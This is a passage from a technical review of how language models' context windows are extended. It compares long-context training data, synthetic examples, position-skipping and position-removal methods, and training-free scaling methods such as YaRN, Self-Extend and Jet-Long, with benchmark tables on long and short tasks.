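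| Model | Sequence lengths | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32K to 128K | 4 billion | *PolicyLong* |
| Metis-1.6 Logos and Praxis | 4K to 160K | 18 billion each | *Think Twice* |
| TrajLong variants | 256K | 40 billion | *TrajLong* |
| German–English model | Up to 1M | 101 billion | *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* |
| K2-Horizon | 8K to 512K | 1.9 trillion | *K2-Horizon* |

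The largest figure, K2-Horizon's, overstates the training needed for extension, because its mid-training also lowers the learning rate and adds reasoning and agent data. Its developers would probably have wanted those changes without a longer window. About 1.1 trillion of the tokens are in 32K sequences, and the stages at 128K and 512K use far fewer. A version for phones and other devices with little memory stops at 128K, because longer windows also need more memory when the model runs.

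Simple retrieval improves early in training. Metis-1.6 Praxis found a planted sentence at 131,072 tokens 18% of the time before extension, 68% after 6 billion tokens of training and 66% after 18 billion. Its sister model, Logos, still gained 1.3 points on RULER at 128K between 12 and 18 billion tokens. The German–English model's developers stopped when the training loss no longer improved. Loss is a risky guide to when to stop, for the same reason that perplexity was misleading in Gao and colleagues' tests of data mixes.

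The Metis result also suggests that a large extension need not hurt short-task performance much. Logos's average on seven short tasks fell only from 62.65 to 62.24 while its window grew fortyfold. However, it used the new window only moderately well, scoring 60 on RULER at 128K compared with 84 at 4K.

### Synthetic long examples

Natural documents rarely include the tasks people give long-context models, such as collecting scattered facts. Developers can use a language model to generate such tasks, but they may not yet have one that handles long documents well.

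Ettinger and colleagues avoided this problem by having OLMo 2 Instruct 32B write tasks from short passages instead of whole documents. They divided papers of 32K to 64K tokens into sections, used word statistics to find each section's most distinctive phrases, and pulled out eight short passages for each phrase. The model turned those passages into a task, such as a quiz, a debate or an encyclopedia entry. Another type of task was to count how many times a common word appeared in the section. The researchers inserted the tasks into the papers at random points, and nearly half of the long text in the final mix contains them.

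Adding these tasks raised RULER scores above those from training on natural papers alone. Some of that gain may come from practice on a similar task, because RULER also has a task about common words. Ettinger and colleagues do not report how the synthetic tasks affected short-context performance.

Adding synthetic data during fine-tuning lowered performance on long tasks. Gao and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write questions and summaries for long documents, then mixed these with the short conversations in UltraChat. The average score on long tasks was 55.7 with no synthetic data, 54.1 with 1% and 43.3 with 50%. Generating the data with a stronger model, Llama-3-70B, did not change the pattern. They suggest that synthetic examples may help mainly when a model has had too little long-context training beforehand, which was not the case for ProLong.

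Other developers start from existing records. TrajLong turns logs of agents at work into tasks that involve retrieving a fact, combining documents or tracking how something changes. Each log appears once, followed by several questions, so the model can train on all of them while processing the long text only once. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes long sequences built from speech recordings by alternating the audio of one clip with the transcript of the next. A minute of audio takes 2,400 tokens, so even a half-hour recording makes a long sequence.

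### Long examples assembled from short instructions

Chen, Tan and colleagues, in *Flora*, build long examples without a writing model. They start with about 1.5 million short instructions and answers, sort them into mathematics, code and general knowledge, and join many from the same category into one input. They then add an instruction that the model can follow only by searching the whole input. It might have to:

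- answer a new question after reading many solved ones
- answer the question that comes two places after a given question
- answer only the questions that have no answer beside them
- give the number of the question that a given answer belongs to

The correct responses come from the original data, so nobody has to write or check new ones. Three more task types come from an earlier method for joining short instructions. Most examples are fairly short. The average length across the set is 9,500 tokens and the maximum is 80K, and examples under 2K are ordinary instructions.

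Chen, Tan and colleagues used this data to extend Llama-3-8B-Instruct's context window from 8K to 80K tokens. Most inputs in LongBench, their main long-context test for this model, are under 20,000 words.

| Version | LongBench | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HumanEval | MATH | IFEval | Short average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.93 | 42.34 | 30.36 | 61.2 | 28.86 | 69.13 | 46.37 |
| Flora, 93,000 examples | 50.73 | 37.14 | 27.46 | 53.66 | 28.58 | 65.25 | 42.42 |
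| Flora, 8,000 examples | 49.23 | – | – | – | – | – | 44.82 |

With the full dataset, Flora's short-task average fell by four points. Other long-context versions of the model lost at least eight points on the same tests, so Flora retains more of the original model's short-task performance, but not all of it. Coding and knowledge scores fell most, while mathematics scores barely changed.

The smaller dataset seems to offer the better trade-off. With less than a tenth of the examples, the model kept most of the LongBench gain and lost only 1.6 points on short tasks. Chen, Tan and colleagues ran this version to compare different length distributions and do not discuss the trade-off.

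They also fine-tuned QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that already had a 128K window, without changing its position encoding. It still lost a little over three points on the same short tests, so the loss must have come from the fine-tuning itself rather than from position scaling. One possible cause is that the Flora examples, unlike QwQ's normal output, have no reasoning steps before the answers.

### Short sequences with distant positions

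One of LongReD's losses skips position numbers so that a short text covers long distances. PoSE (positional skip-wise training), published in 2024, relies entirely on this idea. It cuts a short text into chunks and varies the jumps in position number between them, which exposes the model to many distances.

*EndPrompt* (2026), from researchers at Nankai University, Baidu and elsewhere, objects that a jump in the middle of a text separates words that belong together. Its method leaves the text whole and adds a short closing phrase, such as "This is the end of text, please pay attention here", at the far end of the target window. With 8,180 tokens of text and a 12-token phrase, the positions for a 64K window would be:

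| Part | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 8,180 | 0–8,179 |
| Closing phrase | 12 | 65,524–65,535 |

The model learns short distances from the text and very long ones from predicting the phrase. Training includes no distances between 8,180 and 57,344 tokens, which make up three-quarters of the new range.

The researchers argue that position interpolation makes attention scores change smoothly across this gap. They use Bernstein's inequality, a theorem that limits how quickly a sum of waves can change:

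maximum rate of change ≤ (θ₀ / s) · maximum score

Here θ₀ is the speed of the fastest component pair, 1 radian per token, and s is the factor by which the window grows. The bound is correct but weak, because with s = 8 it allows a score to swing from its highest value to its lowest within about 25 tokens. It is therefore of little use for a gap of 49,000, and the main support for the method is its results.

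The researchers extended Llama-3-8B from 8K to 64K with about 1 billion tokens. They tested short tasks after supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | RULER | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Short average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length sequences | 69.23 | 55.40 | 42.15 | 77.11 | 29.27 | 50.98 |
| EndPrompt | 76.03 | 56.67 | 44.66 | 77.51 | 30.83 | 52.41 |
| PoSE | 78.91 | 56.62 | 43.59 | 77.95 | 31.10 | 52.32 |
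| EndPrompt and PoSE | 79.44 | 56.87 | 46.10 | 78.34 | 32.93 | 53.56 |

Both short-sequence methods beat full-length training on long-context and short-context tests. PoSE scored almost three points higher than EndPrompt on RULER and about the same on short tasks, so cutting the text did no visible harm. The combined version, which splits only the closing phrase, did best on every test, though it solved only three more HumanEval problems than PoSE.

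The full-length model may be a weak comparison. Even on 4K inputs, well inside the native window, it scored 83 on RULER while EndPrompt scored 91, which suggests that its training damaged existing abilities. Better data might have prevented much of that damage, as it did for ProLong. The study's LongBench results are even less reliable, because the scores for full-length training and two other baselines differ by exactly one point in all six categories, and separate measurements would almost never produce that pattern.

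The table also lacks a short-task score for the original model, so it can't show how much any method lost. Other studies report an MMLU score of about 65 or 66 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 55 to 57 here. Fine-tuning or a different way of running the test could explain some of that gap.

EndPrompt used 36.5 GB of memory at 64K, while full-length training used 76 GB, close to the limit of the researchers' 80 GB GPUs. EndPrompt was only 1.41 times as fast, probably because attention accounts for only about half of the arithmetic at 64K. The speedup should be larger for longer windows. But accuracy fell as the target window grew, from a RULER average of 78.4 at 32K to 72.8 at 128K, and doubling the training data to 2 billion tokens did not help.

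### Removing the position encoding

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DroPE, a method that removes RoPE's rotations from every layer of a finished model, then trains the model for a while at its original length. Without rotations, longer inputs no longer produce unfamiliar angles.

The model can still infer word order because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. Earlier research proved that an attention layer can recover positions from this pattern.

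Learning to do so from scratch is slow. At the start of training, all token vectors are nearly alike, so without RoPE a head spreads its attention almost evenly and gets little signal about which positions matter. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with about 500 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and removed RoPE at different points:

| RoPE removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
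| Halfway through | 22.42 |
| After seven-eighths of training | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

RoPE helps a model learn, but the model can do without it by the end of training. Researchers then removed RoPE from finished models, including two from the small SmolLM family, which have a native window of 2,048 tokens. The 360-million-parameter model regained over 95% of its performance on short tasks within 5 billion tokens of further training, and more training brought it level with the original.

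| Model | Original short average | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 60.25 | 60.62 |

These averages cover six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. None requires the model to write out a calculation or a program, and several extended models lost the most on tasks of that kind. Gelberg and colleagues did not use the same tokens to train a version that kept RoPE, so the small gains may also come from additional training. They give no short-task scores for the largest model they converted, Llama 2 7B.

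On inputs twice the native window, the smaller SmolLM found a planted fact 75% of the time after DroPE, compared with 48% for the original model scaled with YaRN. The advantage was smaller in broader tests. Across all of LongBench, DroPE averaged 13.8 and YaRN 13.1, both very low scores. Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long tasks after DroPE, against 21.9 with the best scaling method. The DroPE models in these comparisons were trained on at least 20 billion more tokens, while the scaled models had no further training. Gelberg and colleagues did not compare DroPE with training on long sequences, which it is meant to avoid.

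DroPE still needs some long text. Gelberg and colleagues sharpen the softmax slightly for long inputs and choose the amount by measuring perplexity on text of the target length, though this requires far less text than training does. DroPE also does not save tokens. Llama 2 7B needed 20 billion, as many as ProLong's whole 64K stage, although each token takes only about half as much arithmetic at the native length of 4K.

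## How training-free methods treat short inputs

Training-free methods can degrade short-context performance even though they leave the model's weights unchanged. Llama-3-8B, for example, lost two points when only its RoPE base was increased. The risk depends on what the method does to an input that already fits the native window.

| Family | Example | Same computation inside the native window? | When a conversation outgrows the native window | Added cost at inference |
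|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaling | YaRN as usually deployed | No | The same scaling continues up to the new limit | None |
| Length-dependent scaling | Dynamic NTK | Yes | The rotations change with every token | Rotating stored keys again |
| Fixed grouping of positions | Self-Extend | Only between nearby tokens, unless switched off | The same grouping continues up to a limit | A second attention calculation, which good software mostly avoids |
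| Chunked positions | Dual Chunk Attention | Yes, with suitable settings | Encoded distances stop growing | Little |
| Length-dependent grouping | Jet-Long | Yes | The grouping gets coarser in steps | Long inputs take somewhat longer to read |
| Dropping distant tokens | StreamingLLM, LM-Infinite | Yes, if the input fits the retained span | The model loses older text | None; it saves work |
| Retrieving distant tokens | InfLLM | Yes, if the input fits the local span | The model sees only selected parts of older text | Searching and loading stored text |

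"Same" here means mathematically the same. Different software can round numbers differently, which occasionally changes a word of the output.

### Fixed scaling

With fixed scaling, a developer picks the scale factor for the longest input they expect and applies it to every input. Peng and colleagues note that this can lower performance inside the native window and that the model fails abruptly once the input exceeds the new limit. Fixed scaling is simple in practice because the software calculates the rotations once and reuses them, so scaling adds no work, and stored keys stay valid as a conversation grows.

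Alibaba's Qwen team lets users decide whether to enable YaRN. In a model card reproduced in nbroad's proposed edit, *remove part about long context modifications*, the team tells users to enable it with a factor of 4 for inputs over 32,768 tokens. It also warns that vLLM, a popular program for running models, supports only a constant scale factor, "potentially impacting performance on shorter texts". In *Clarifications on how to use YaRN*, a Qwen developer told Downtown-Case that a factor of 4 extends Qwen2.5's window to 128K but may reduce accuracy at shorter lengths. The developer thought a factor of 2 might be enough for 64K, depending on the user's own tests.

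Choosing the smaller factor is sensible because a larger one does more harm to short inputs. Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of LLaMA 7B, without further training, on ten long mathematical documents. The original model had a perplexity of 4.05 at its native 2,048 tokens.

| Factor | Position interpolation | Larger base (NTK-aware) | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.36 | 4.08 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 7.09 | 4.27 | 4.19 |
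| 8 | over 10 | 4.64 | 4.37 |
| 16 | over 100 | 5.23 | 4.61 |

YaRN does the least damage, but none of the methods matches the original model at any factor.

In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested YaRN on Qwen3 base models with the factor of 4 that Qwen suggests. On books, the 8B model's perplexity rose from 8.64 to 8.93 at 4K and from 9.25 to 11.51 at 32K, the full native window. The 1.7B model's perplexity rose much more, from 11.59 to 22.28 at 16K.

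The practice continues in newer models. Li reports that Qwen3.6, which has a native window of 262K tokens, comes with a YaRN configuration for about 1 million. Someone who serves both short and long requests could run one copy of the model with YaRN and one without, and route each request by length. This keeps YaRN from affecting short requests but requires more hardware.

### Scaling that follows the input length

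The alternative is to calculate the scale factor from the current input:

s = max(1, current length / native window)

Dynamic scaling keeps the scale factor s at 1 for inputs up to the native window, so the model uses its original RoPE rotations. For longer inputs, s is the input length divided by the native window. In Llama 2, which has a native window of 4,096 tokens, an input of 5,000 tokens gives a factor of 1.22. With NTK-aware scaling, this factor raises the RoPE base from 10,000 to about 12,250. This combination, called Dynamic NTK, first appeared in a Reddit post in 2023, and Alibaba used it in the original Qwen 7B.

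Peng and colleagues applied the same rule to YaRN. LLaMA 7B kept its original perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens. At 8,192 tokens its perplexity was 3.65, compared with 4.18 for YaRN with a fixed factor of 16. At 32,768 tokens both methods use a factor of 16, and both had a perplexity of 3.45. Adjusting the factor therefore helps moderately long inputs as well as short ones, because each input is scaled only as much as its length requires.

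Once a conversation grows past the native window, every new token changes s, so the stored-key problem described for LongRoPE2 arises at every step instead of once.

Li mentions that fixing the factor for a whole session avoids this by keeping everything consistent, but the operator then has to guess how long the session will become. A factor of 1 fails if the conversation outgrows the native window, and a larger factor scales the opening messages as fixed YaRN would.

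Adjusting the factor also can't make a model handle every input length without further training. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* that position interpolation and NTK-aware scaling usually raise perplexity notably without such training, especially on inputs more than twice the native length.

### Exact positions nearby, shared positions far away

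A different approach keeps the original rotation speeds and changes the position numbers instead. It relies on the idea that a model needs the exact order of nearby words but only the rough location of distant ones. Jin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Maybe LongLM*, call their version Self-Extend. It has two settings, a neighbour window w and a group size G. For each attention layer, it works as follows:

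1. Calculate attention scores with the ordinary positions.
2. Divide every position by G and round down. With G = 4, tokens 0 to 3 share position 0, tokens 4 to 7 share position 1, and so on.
3. Add w − ⌊w/G⌋ to the grouped position of each query, so that encoded distances continue smoothly from the edge of the neighbour window. Then calculate a second set of scores.
4. Use the ordinary score for tokens less than w apart and the grouped score for all others, and apply one softmax to the combined scores.

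Tokens in a group keep their own keys and values, so the model can still tell their content apart, but the rotations no longer encode their order within the group.

The maximum length follows from counting positions. A model with a native window of L tokens has L familiar positions. Self-Extend spends w of them on nearby tokens, one each, and each of the remaining L − w covers G tokens:

maximum length = (L − w) · G + w

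For Llama 2, with L = 4,096, w = 1,024 and G = 4, this gives 3,072 × 4 + 1,024 = 13,312 tokens. With those settings, the distances from later tokens back to the first token of the input become:

| True distance | Encoded distance |
|---|---|
| 500 | 500 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 3,000 | 1,518 |
| 4,095 | 1,791 |
| 13,311 | 4,095 |

Self-Extend changes the distances in the third and fourth rows even though they fall inside the native window and the model could already handle them. Inputs of up to 1,024 tokens are unaffected, but grouping applies to a quarter of the token pairs in a 2,048-token input and 56% of those in a 4,096-token input.

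Jin and colleagues found almost no effect on ordinary short tasks. They tested Llama 2 7B, its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The largest change in any score was 0.46 points, a gain for Mistral on GSM8K.

The test is less demanding than it looks for three of the models, because much of the text fell inside their 1,024-token neighbour window. The examples in four of the tests average somewhat more than 700 words. TruthfulQA examples are even shorter, and no TruthfulQA score changed by more than 0.01. The result for Phi-2 is more informative because its window was only 512 tokens. Its scores also changed by no more than 0.31.

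Jin and colleagues then shrank Phi-2's neighbour window further. This made little difference while the window stayed above 128 tokens, but at 64 tokens, large group sizes noticeably hurt performance. MMLU and HellaSwag scores also fell steadily as the group size grew, regardless of the window size.

A user can avoid these changes by switching Self-Extend off for inputs that fit the native window, as Jin and colleagues suggest. If a conversation then outgrows the window, the software has to turn grouping on, but the keys and values already stored were computed without it. Leaving grouping on throughout avoids this problem because the encoded distance between two tokens does not depend on how much text follows them.

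The limit of 13,312 tokens is also optimistic. A training sequence of 4,096 tokens contains 2,048 pairs that are 2,048 tokens apart but only one pair that is 4,095 apart, so the model gets little practice with the largest distances. Jin and colleagues found by experiment that it works best to stay within about half the native window:

w + (N − w) / G < L / 2

Here N is the target length. With the settings above, this limits N to about 5,120 tokens. Reaching 13,312 tokens would take a group size above 12, which would make positions coarser. The paper's 16K version of Llama 2 uses groups of 16.

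A simple implementation of Self-Extend nearly doubles the attention computation because it calculates two sets of scores. Jin and colleagues argue that software which processes attention in blocks can make the extra computation negligible, presumably because only blocks on the edge of the neighbour window need both calculations. Without such software, Self-Extend can be impractical. Tang and colleagues left it out of their tests at 512K and 1 million tokens because the standard version needs two rotated copies of the stored keys.

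### Dual Chunk Attention

Dual Chunk Attention, the method that An and colleagues propose, reaches a similar result by cutting the input into chunks. For Llama 2, they use chunks of 3,072 tokens, three-quarters of the native window. Each key gets its position within its own chunk, from 0 to 3,071. The query's position depends on where the key is:

- If the key is in the same chunk, the query uses its own position in that chunk, which gives the exact distance.
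- If the key is in the previous chunk, the query's position continues from 3,072 for the first 1,024 tokens of the chunk and then stays at 4,095.
- If the key is further back, the query's position is always 4,095.

For a query at token 10,000, which is in the fourth chunk, the distances to four earlier tokens are:

| Earlier token | Chunk | True distance | Encoded distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
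| 6,244 | 3 | 3,756 | 3,756 |
| 3,172 | 2 | 6,828 | 3,995 |
| 100 | 1 | 9,900 | 3,995 |

The last two tokens are more than 3,000 tokens apart but have the same encoded distance because each is 100 tokens into its chunk, so the rotations don't encode which came first. Self-Extend avoids this ambiguity by keeping distant groups in order.

With these settings, the model processes inputs within its native window exactly as it did before the extension. A 4,096-token input fills one 3,072-token chunk and the first 1,024 tokens of the next, and all distances between its tokens are exact. In general, distances are exact for inputs up to the chunk size plus the local window, which is the number of tokens into a new chunk over which the query's position keeps increasing (here 1,024). If this sum is smaller than the native window, the longest inputs that fit the window are processed differently than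 in the original model.

Each key keeps the same position as a conversation grows, so stored keys never need rotating again. No encoded distance exceeds 4,095, however long the input. An and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B could handle more than 100,000 tokens this way. With Flash Attention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, they measured memory use and speed comparable to the original model's.

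The method can also be combined with position scaling. An and colleagues applied it to models that had already been trained to handle 32K tokens and extended them to 192K. Li notes that Qwen2 used it with YaRN. The effect on short inputs then depends on the scaling, and a fixed YaRN factor would still alter how the model processes them.

### Jet-Long

Jet-Long, from Nvidia, takes Self-Extend's two-part design and ties the group size to the current length:

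G = max(1, ⌈current length / native window⌉)

Qwen3's base models have a native window of 32,768 tokens. Up to that length, the group size G is 1 and the calculation is the same as ordinary attention. G is 2 up to 65,536 tokens, 3 up to 98,304 and 4 up to 131,072. G is always the smallest whole number that keeps positions within the native window, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

Tokens up to 2,048 apart always keep their exact distance. When Tang and colleagues removed this window of exact distances, RULER scores at 64K and above fell below 5. Any window from 512 to 4,096 tokens gave scores within two points of the best.

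Jet-Long's published formula has no constant like the one Self-Extend uses to join the two regions. At G = 4, a token 2,048 positions back has an encoded distance of 2,048, while a token 2,052 positions back has an encoded distance of only 513. Jet-Long scores well despite this jump, so either the jump does not hurt performance or smoothing it would raise scores further. Tang and colleagues did not test a smoothed version.

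When a conversation crosses a boundary, G changes, which changes the correct angles of distant keys. Jet-Long stores each key at its original position and applies a correction during attention. Rotations add up, so rotating a key from position k by the angle for ⌊k/G⌋ − k positions gives it exactly the angle it would have at position ⌊k/G⌋. But the stored keys and values still reflect attention calculated under the old grouping.

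To measure the effect, Tang and colleagues compared continuing from the stored values with reprocessing the whole text, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base at 98,304 tokens, where G goes from 3 to 4. The largest difference in the model's raw next-token scores averaged 0.18 before this boundary and 0.80 after it, but both methods ranked the same token first in all five cases after the change. They also examined 9,247 RULER answers during which G changed. These scored 0.74 points lower than similar answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.83 points lower to 0.35 higher.

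The direct comparison tests a mild change. Raising the group size G from 3 to 4 shortens the encoded distances to distant tokens by a quarter, whereas raising it from 1 to 2, when an input first exceeds the native window, halves them. A comparison at that point would be more informative about ordinary conversations that run slightly past that window.

Jet-Long's speed depends heavily on how it is implemented. The method calculates attention three times: exactly for nearby tokens, with grouping for all tokens, and with grouping for nearby tokens only. It adds the first two results and subtracts the third. When one optimised program combined all three calculations on an H100 GPU, reading an input of 64K to 128K tokens was 7% to 12% slower than in the same program without grouping, and writing the answer took about the same time. In a simpler version, writing ran at 15% to 21% of the speed of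 FlashAttention-3, the standard fast software for that GPU. For inputs within the model's native window, the software skips the extra steps and runs at 97% to 100% of normal speed.

### Scores inside the native window

Tang and colleagues ran RULER at lengths that fit the native window, so we can check these descriptions against measured scores. Llama-3-8B has a native window of 8K, and the two Qwen3 models, tested in their post-trained versions, have 32K. The scores are averages over three generated sets of questions.

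| Method | Llama-3-8B, 4K | Llama-3-8B, 8K | Qwen3-1.7B, 4K | Qwen3-1.7B, 32K | Qwen3-8B, 4K | Qwen3-8B, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.36 | 91.54 | 81.50 | 63.85 | 84.60 | 77.59 |
| YaRN, fixed | 77.14 | 63.39 | 72.06 | 27.45 | 84.81 | 76.19 |
| Dynamic NTK | 93.26 | 91.50 | 81.49 | 63.82 | 84.63 | 77.76 |
| Self-Extend | 89.52 | 86.28 | 80.86 | 57.83 | 82.36 | 76.81 |
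| Dual Chunk Attention | 93.25 | 91.49 | 81.51 | 57.85 | 84.60 | 76.29 |
| Jet-Long | 93.15 | 91.38 | 81.38 | 63.68 | 84.51 | 77.48 |

Dynamic NTK and Jet-Long stay within about 0.2 points of the original model throughout, as expected if they perform the same calculation as the original. Fixed YaRN loses up to 36 points. Part of its loss on Qwen3-1.7B at 32K comes from empty answers, which made up a tenth or more of the output on at least one question set.

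YaRN can improve a model's score on short inputs. On Qwen3-8B it scored 81.03 at 8K, against 78.83 for the original model, but it lost seven points at 16K. A user can't assume that a larger model is safe, because YaRN lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 74.71 to 62.20 at its full native window of 256K.

On RULER, Llama-3-8B loses four to five points with Self-Extend at a group size of 19, far more than in Jin and colleagues' own short tests. With a group size of 32, the loss grows to seven points at 8K. RULER inputs of 4K and 8K extend well beyond a neighbour window of 1,024 tokens, and the answer often lies in the grouped part. The two results are compatible because Self-Extend does little to a typical MMLU question but noticeably affects a document of several thousand tokens, even one that fits in the model's original context window.

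Dual Chunk Attention's scores depend heavily on its settings. The Llama figures come from chunks of 7,168 tokens and a local window of 1,024, which add up to the native 8,192. With chunks of 5,120, distances are exact only up to 6,144 tokens, and the model matched the original at 4K but lost 2.4 points at 8K. For the Qwen3 base models, Tang and colleagues chose settings that add up to 24,576, below the native 32,768. If they used the same settings for the post-trained models, that would explain why Qwen3-1.7B matches the original at 16K but loses six points at 32K.

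These RULER losses don't translate directly into points on MMLU or GSM8K.

### Dropping or retrieving distant text

The remaining methods avoid unfamiliar distances by limiting how many tokens the model attends to. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that when a model keeps only the most recent tokens, performance collapses once the first few tokens of the text drop out, because they act as "attention sinks" that take a large share of the attention weight. The paper's method, StreamingLLM, keeps those first tokens along with the recent ones and can process texts of up to 4 million tokens. LM-Infinite (2023) applies a similar pattern as an attention mask.

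Suppose StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the latest 4,092. The model processes an input of up to 4,096 tokens as usual because no tokens are dropped. After 10,000 tokens, it can attend only to tokens 0 to 3 and 5,908 to 9,999. If the user gave a delivery address at token 2,000, the model can no longer attend to it. Memory use and computation per token stop growing, so these methods need less of both than ordinary attention on long texts.

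Some trace of the address could survive in later tokens, which the model processed while the address was still visible. But Jin and colleagues' tests of a similar restriction suggest that such traces are of little use for exact recall. With a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, Mistral-7B-Instruct could not retrieve a five-digit number from outside the window. With Self-Extend, it found the number at every length they tested, up to 24K tokens.

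Perplexity doesn't show whether a model can use a long context, since a model can predict most words from nearby text. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this with a method designed to be useless for long contexts, which cuts a text into separate pieces of 4,096 tokens. On 16,384 tokens of text from books, it gave Llama 2 7B Chat a perplexity of 8.86, better than the 9.27 from Self-Extend. Low perplexity at 4 million tokens is therefore not evidence that a model can use that much context.

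InfLLM, from 2024, is designed to recover some of what the other methods discard. It stores older text in blocks outside the attention window, compares the current queries with a few representative tokens from each block, and loads the blocks that match best. Retrieved tokens all share one distant position, so the rotations don't encode their order. The model can use the address at token 2,000 again if the search finds its block. Counting every complaint in a long log is harder because they are spread over more blocks than the method loads at once. Searching and moving blocks takes time, though the model attends to far fewer tokens than it would with full attention.

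These methods leave short inputs alone only if they retain enough tokens, and some common software sets that number well below the native window. Qwen explains in its instructions for running Qwen3 that llama.cpp and Ollama, two programs for running models on personal computers, can generate indefinitely by discarding earlier tokens. Ollama's default context at the time was 2,048 tokens, a sixteenth of Qwen3's native window, and Qwen advises users to change it. With that default, a 3,000-token conversation could lose its opening messages, even though the model was trained to handle conversations ten times as long.

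## Whether training-free extension keeps abilities more stable than training

Some training-free methods guarantee stability on short inputs, meaning that extension leaves the model's answers to them unchanged. Stability across lengths means that a skill that works on a short input, such as answering a question about a page of text, still works when that page sits inside a 100,000-token input. Models trained on long text have usually done better at this in direct comparisons.

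### The case for leaving the weights alone

Tang and colleagues, who developed Jet-Long, argue that extending the context window without changing the weights avoids the expense of long training, the need for scarce long texts, and the decline in short-input performance that long-context fine-tuning often causes. They also describe training-free extension as the main way people lengthen the context windows of open-weight models, because a single released model has to serve users with very different input lengths.

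Users can also switch off a training-free method, whereas extension by training is harder to undo. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B for a 32K window with a larger RoPE base, then tried different scale factors at inference. On two books at 4K tokens, the original model had a perplexity of 7.65 and the trained model 7.69. When they removed the scaling and ran the trained model with the original rotations, its perplexity rose to 12.64.

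A developer who extends a model's context window through training can still use the original model for short requests, but running both models is easier for a large provider than for someone with a laptop.

### The case against

Gao and colleagues found with Llama-3-8B that fixed scaling can reduce performance on short inputs nearly as much as training on a weak data mix. Methods that don't change how the model processes inputs within its native window avoid this problem.

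A model can accept a long input and still use it badly. With Jet-Long, Qwen3-1.7B-Base found a single planted sentence in 64K tokens every time, but that test didn't reveal its weakness on other tasks. It scored 1.6% on the hardest RULER retrieval task, which surrounds the target with similar decoys, and 0.3% on picking out the most common words. The 8B model scored 70.8% and 47.3% on the same two tasks, so much of the weakness comes from the small model rather than from Jet-Long.

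Familiar rotations solve only part of the problem of long inputs. Tang and colleagues point out that attention also spreads out as the number of tokens grows, and that Jet-Long doesn't address this. Suppose a head scores one relevant token 9 points above every other token. The softmax gives that token a weight of

e⁹ / (e⁹ + n)

where n is the number of other tokens. The weight is about 50% with 8,000 other tokens, 11% with 64,000 and 6% with 128,000. Training on long text can teach the model to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply. A training-free method can only sharpen all the scores together, as YaRN's multiplier does.

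### Llama 2 from 4K to 32K

Lu and colleagues compared ten extended versions of Llama 2 7B, three of them training-free. Most of the others were trained on the same 1 billion tokens at a context length of 32K. Those tokens came from the same kind of SlimPajama mix that did worse than ProLong's data in Gao and colleagues' tests, so the training data was not especially good.

The strongest version trained at 32K used NTK-aware scaling. These are its RULER scores beside those of Self-Extend:

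| RULER task | Original, 4K | Self-Extend, 4K | Trained, 4K | Self-Extend, 32K | Trained, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted fact | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 99.0 |
| One fact among many similar ones | 88.0 | 26.0 | 97.4 | 2.4 | 39.4 |
| Following variable assignments | 57.7 | 8.9 | 98.2 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Questions on a passage | 62.2 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 20.6 | 34.4 |
| All 13 tasks | 80.9 | 65.0 | 86.6 | 29.5 | 59.4 |

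The trained model did better than Self-Extend at both lengths. Perplexity on books at 32K reflected little of the gap, at 6.11 for Self-Extend and 5.79 for the trained model.

The settings put Self-Extend at a disadvantage, though. Lu and colleagues used groups of 64 tokens, about twice the size that Jin and colleagues' rule of thumb requires for 32K, and larger groups make more positions indistinguishable. They also left grouping on at 4K, where switching it off would have kept the original model's 80.9. The trained version, by contrast, benefited from a search for a good scale factor.

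Training-free extension can preserve performance at short context lengths but fail at longer ones. Dynamic NTK, applied without training, matched the original model's score of 81.1 at 4K but scored 0.7 at 32K.

The study included no MMLU, GSM8K or similar test. The closest substitute is a pair of code-completion tests in LongBench, one averaging about 1,200 words and the other about 4,200. Here the trained model did much worse:

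| Version | Two code tests | Other 14 LongBench tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0 | 28.3 |
| Self-Extend | 64.2 | 29.3 |
| Trained, NTK-aware | 52.9 | 32.8 |

Training lowered the code average by 12 points and raised the rest by 4.5. Self-Extend avoided the drop in code. Lu and colleagues suggest that extension helps a model predict text far into a long input but hurts it near the start. The original model had the lowest loss over the first 4,000 tokens, which fits this suggestion, but on books its perplexity at 4K was only 0.02 lower than the trained model's, far too little to explain the drop in code.

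Training can also severely damage a model when the method suits it poorly. Lu and colleagues applied the same training to Phi-2, which has a 2K window. The original model scored 83.7 on RULER at 2K. Training with NTK-aware scaling lowered the score to 81.2, and training with position interpolation lowered it to 25.5.

### Qwen models from 32K to 128K

The best direct evidence on newer models comes from Choudhary, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Attend*. Their method adds a small router to each attention layer that controls whether each token attends beyond the most recent 4,096 tokens. For comparison, they trained ordinary versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 128K-token sequences and applied two training-free methods to the original weights. They trained the 7B and 8B models on 25 billion tokens. Training updated only the attention and normalisation layers.

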